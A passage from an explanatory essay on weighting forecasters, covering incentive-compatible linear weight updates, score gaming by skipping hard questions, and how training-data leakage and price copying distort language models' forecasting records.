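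Forecasters who care about influence may also exaggerate when there is no prize. Suppose a large crowd starts with equal weights, everyone else says 50%, and the analyst uses exponential weights with η = ½. A forecaster who believes 70% gets the largest expected weight by saying 75%. A linear update removes this incentive:

new wᵢ = wᵢ(1 + L̄ − Lᵢ),

where Lᵢ is her Brier score on the latest question and L̄ is the weighted average of everyone's. Because her own score enters in a straight line, she maximises her expected weight on the next question by being honest. After the bill passes, this rule gives A, B and C weights of 41%, 39% and 20%.

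Weighting experts by their average scores also rewards them for avoiding hard questions. A forecaster who expects to score 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones can improve her average from 0.15 to 0.05 by skipping the hard half. Comparing her with others on the same questions removes this advantage, but she can still gain by skipping questions on which she expects to do worse than they do. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the choice of which questions to skip can itself be a sign of skill. But her record then covers only the questions that suited her, and she may not do as well on the others.

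For language models, a record belongs to one version, and its value fades as the model's knowledge gets older. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on questions resolved after their training data ended, and four did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. An analyst can give a new version a record immediately by testing it on past events, but it may have seen the answers in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructions to ignore later knowledge fail, because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. Stated cut-off dates are unreliable too. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 to give the date of a meeting that November, though it might have guessed. Even partial leakage can distort a record badly, since moving a forecast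 halfway to the right answer cuts its Brier score by 75%. A good score may also come from copying other forecasters. On ForecastBench, which supplies market prices for some questions, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the prices they were given, and that none had beaten them by more than luck could explain. The safest record comes from questions that were still open when the model answered them, so each new version has to build its own record from scratch.
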